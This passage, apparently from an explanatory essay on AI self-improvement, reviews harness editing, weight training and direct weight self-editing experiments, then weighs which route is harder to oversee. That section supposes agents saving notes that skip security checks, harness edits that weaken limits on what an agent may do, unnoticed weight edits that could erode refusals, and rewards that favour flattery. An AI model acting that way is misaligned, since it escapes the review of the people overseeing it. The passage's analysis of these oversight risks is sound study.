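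In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) let one system change both the harness and the weights. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the first harness for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After each run, a second Claude agent reads the full record and either rewrites the harness or uses reinforcement learning to train a small set of weights added to the model. It also picks the training method. On one task where most attempts failed, for example, it chose a method that emphasizes rare successes.

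Hebbar and colleagues tested SIA on three unrelated tasks. On each one, the agent edited the harness until progress stalled and then started changing the weights.

| Task | First harness | Harness changes only | Harness and weights | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 criminal charges in Chinese law | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Time taken by a chip routine used in predicting protein structures, in microseconds | About 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
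| Cleaning up noisy gene data (a perfect score is 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

*SIA* (2026), a review of the paper from An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, says that changing the harness and training the weights together produced gains that neither reaches alone. Hebbar and colleagues tested only half of that claim. They compared the full system with harness changes alone, but not with weight training alone on the first harness, so training might have done just as well without the harness changes. The review also points out that each result comes from a single run.

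The legal result may also be inflated by overfitting, because during training the model was rewarded for how accurately the programs it wrote classified the 913 test cases. A score near 60% on 913 cases has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good programs could add about five points by chance. That alone can't explain a 20-point rise, but repeated training against the same score can overfit more than a single choice would.

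Hebbar and colleagues' gene example suggests that a harness could supply the knowledge their model gained from training, although they conclude that no harness could. Most of the final gain came from two lines of code that rounded the estimates to whole numbers no lower than zero, since a cell can't contain a negative or fractional number of molecules. Anyone could add those lines to a harness. The trained model found an idea that the harness search had missed, but using it doesn't require new weights.

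The limitations of gpt-oss-120b may also partly explain why the gains from harness changes seemed limited. The review reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 made the chip routine 1.5 times as fast, compared with 1.14 times for SIA's harness changes alone. Both were far below the 14 times that SIA reached after training.

These tests suggest that prompts work better when a model lacks instructions, and training works better when it needs to improve at finding solutions. They provide less evidence about the algorithmic route itself, because both GRPO and SIA changed the weights using methods that people had already invented.

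### Between context and training

SEAL, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2025, updates a model's weights using what the model reads. The model writes a "self-edit", a set of training examples that may also include training settings. For instance, after reading a shop's refund policy, it could write 20 questions and answers about refunds, and then be fine-tuned on them. The researchers also trained the model to write better self-edits, with a reward based on how well the updated model performed.

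El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial que puede escribir su propio* (2025) reports that SEAL succeeded 72.5% of the time in a test of learning from a few examples. It outperformed both a model that only had the examples in its context and one that wrote self-edits without practice. However, repeated self-edits caused *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new damages performance on earlier tasks. ACE's playbook is less prone to this because adding an entry leaves the others unchanged.

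Another approach changes the weights without training. Two experiments published in November 2026 show that a model can sometimes interpret a network well enough to edit it, which sceptics of seed AI had doubted.

In the first, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeated itself on mathematics problems until it reached its length limit. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra could read and change the weights with Python code and run the model on practice problems up to 50 times. It traced the repetition to a signal from two layers and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20 hours.

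The edit removed an obstacle without teaching the model any mathematics. The share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (preprint, 16 November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B edit itself. In each session, the model received a copy of its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems. It could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times, but the software blocked all the usual training tools.

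In one session, the model compared its internal state on 20 answers that finished with its state on 20 that ran out of space. The average difference gave it a direction, u, which is a list of numbers scaled to length one. It then edited two tables of weights, W, in an early layer so that they wrote 5% less along that direction:

W ← W − 0.05 · u · uᵀ · W

This raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The best edit came from a later series of eight sessions, in which the software also checked each edit on a reserved set of problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted edits in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The last edit increased one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, and accuracy reached 63.8%. Again, fewer answers ran out of space.

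Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. These gains did not compound, because every session started from the original weights and no edit built on an earlier one. Three unrelated edits would appear in rising order of accuracy one time in six by chance. The loop was not recursive either, because an improved model never made the next edit. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) had found no independent replication by 26 November.

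The effect of size is the most interesting evidence for future self-improvement. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to themselves, and the 9-billion version's accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Only the largest measured its own internal state and used the results to choose an edit. In another test, the researchers overwrote a block of weights with noise in a copy of the largest model. The model located the damaged block, and its repair raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. If this ability keeps growing with size, larger models may find more useful edits, though the researchers tested only one family of models.

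A harness can deal with endless repetition too. The Kimi K3 harness, for example, gained a loop detector that could stop a stuck answer and restart it. But every restart uses extra compute, whereas an edit to the weights adds no compute to later answers.

### How each route helps the other

An agent with a better harness leaves better records of how to do a task, and developers can train the next model on those records. One example is the agent that learned to keep requesting pages from an app until one came back empty. Developers could remove the note from the records of its successes and train a new model on the edited records. The new model might then request every page without a note.

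Lee and colleagues studied the first half of this loop, in which the harness improves while the model stays fixed. Their harness is plain text that sets out each agent's role and instructions, what the agents tell one another, and when each one runs. In each round, the agents do the task, a language model compares the result with the previous one, and another model uses the history of comparisons to revise the harness. Each round needs only one new attempt and one comparison, whereas comparing every pair of ten harnesses would take ten attempts and 45 comparisons.

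In a test on 30 synthetic research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, three Claude models won more comparisons with revised harnesses than with unrevised harnesses and more reasoning effort. For Opus 4.8, the revised harness also cut the cost by up to 60%. The models wrote about as much text as before, so the gain seems to have come from giving each agent more relevant information.

However, language models judged both the revisions and the final results, so the harnesses may partly have adapted to what such judges rate highly. The study also doesn't show whether the second half of the loop works, since a record that scores well with a judge may not be good training material.

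Other systems do train on the records. *CoEvo-RSI* describes Co-Harness and WHALE, which both alternate between improving the harness and fine-tuning the model on what it produces. *HELIX* (2026) describes another, Harness X v3, which combines harness changes with GRPO. *CoEvo-RSI*'s own system keeps old versions of the harness and the model. When it changes the harness, it can go back to an earlier model or merge several, because the latest model may have lost an ability that the new harness needs.

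A better model can also make better use of its context. The harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about 10 points more than it raised 3.5 Sonnet's, although the two models had started almost level. But ACE gained almost nothing when a stronger model wrote the lessons for its playbook.

If both effects are strong enough, AI could improve faster through the two routes together than through either one alone. Agents would collect useful methods in their context every day, and each training run would make some of those methods permanent. The new model would start from a higher level and collect more. But each full cycle would still involve the cost and delay of a training run.

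### Which route is harder to oversee

People can read a model's context and delete anything harmful, but they may not do so in time. Developers usually test a system before release, but its context can keep changing afterwards. *Harness^2* (2026), for example, describes a system that improves its harness as it works through a stream of tasks, without correct answers to check against and without returning to earlier tasks. Reading everything also takes time. An agent that saves 10,000 tokens of notes a day has about 375,000 words after 50 days, which would take a person around 25 hours to read.

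A mistake can also spread if many agents share a library of notes. Suppose one agent finds that a task goes faster without a security check and saves this as a shortcut. Every agent that retrieves the note may then skip the check, even though they all passed their tests before release. Agents that can edit their own harness have even more ways to cause harm. The blog post on harnesses describes a DeepSeek harness in which almost every part can be replaced, including the loop that controls the agent. It warns that an edit could weaken the limits on what the agent may do.

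A new training algorithm can affect a leading model only through a training run. The run takes weeks and uses many chips, so it is hard to start unnoticed, and developers can test the finished model before anyone uses it. But they have to test everything again, because a new model may behave badly even if the previous one behaved well.

Developers who improve context have to create such a checkpoint themselves. They could save the tested version of the notes and harness, and repeat the safety tests after each batch of changes. Lee and colleagues describe Self-Harness, a system that already tests each proposed edit against the current harness. This testing needs no training run. It checks only whether the agent still does its tasks, but it could include safety tests too.

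Direct weight editing combines the disadvantages of both routes. Each of the sessions behind Fan and colleagues' largest gains took only a few hours on one graphics chip, so an edit could easily go unnoticed. An edit's effects are also hard to predict from its code, even though the code is short and readable. Astra's edit targeted repetition in mathematics problems, but it also raised the small model's score on a test of following instructions from 21.0% to 62.3%. That side effect was welcome, but another edit might weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. Fan and colleagues say that a person should approve every self-edited model after safety tests, but as The Rio Times points out, their own experiments measured only accuracy and whether answers finished.

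Quintin Pope, with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, argues that AI systems that improve their training data are riskier than ones that improve architectures and other parts of the training algorithm. (They treat data as separate from the algorithm.) They give three reasons:

- A model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. A transformer learns more from its context than an LSTM does, but there is little reason to expect one of them to be more hostile to users.
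- Models were already good at selecting and rewriting data when Pope and his co-authors made the argument, but were far from human level at AI research.
- New architectures seldom interfere with safety training. If developers replaced attention with another mechanism, they could probably still train the model on human preferences, though they might have to adjust the settings.

Their main worry is that small biases will grow. Suppose half the texts about some group of people are favourable, and a model that cleans up the training data wrongly removes a tenth of the favourable ones as implausible. If this happens five times, favourable texts fall to about 37% of the total. The decline could be faster, because each new model would learn from a more biased collection and might remove a larger share.

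The first reason is convincing for optimizers and most architectures, but much weaker for objectives, which Pope and his co-authors also count as part of the algorithm. A system that changed the reward in reinforcement learning from "the user's problem is solved" to "the user says the problem is solved" would encourage flattery without changing the data. The second reason has become somewhat weaker since agents began running training experiments, although they are still better at tuning than at inventing architectures. Even an improvement that doesn't affect a model's values can increase the danger if it makes new models arrive faster than people can test them.

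Most of the argument also applies to context. Notes are a kind of data, and they can change behaviour immediately, as GEPA's harmful prompt did. Models can already write notes and act on them. Biases can also grow if an agent's notes influence what it looks for and which lessons it saves next. Pope and his co-authors observe that human values have changed mostly through culture, with little change in the brain's basic learning methods. Shared notes are the closest thing AI agents have to a culture.

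The two routes are less alike in how easily developers can undo the damage. As long as the weights stay fixed, developers can delete a biased set of notes and return to the model they tested. They lose this option once they train a successor on records that the notes helped to produce. Deleting the note about skipping the security check might not help then, because the new model might have learned to skip the check without the note.
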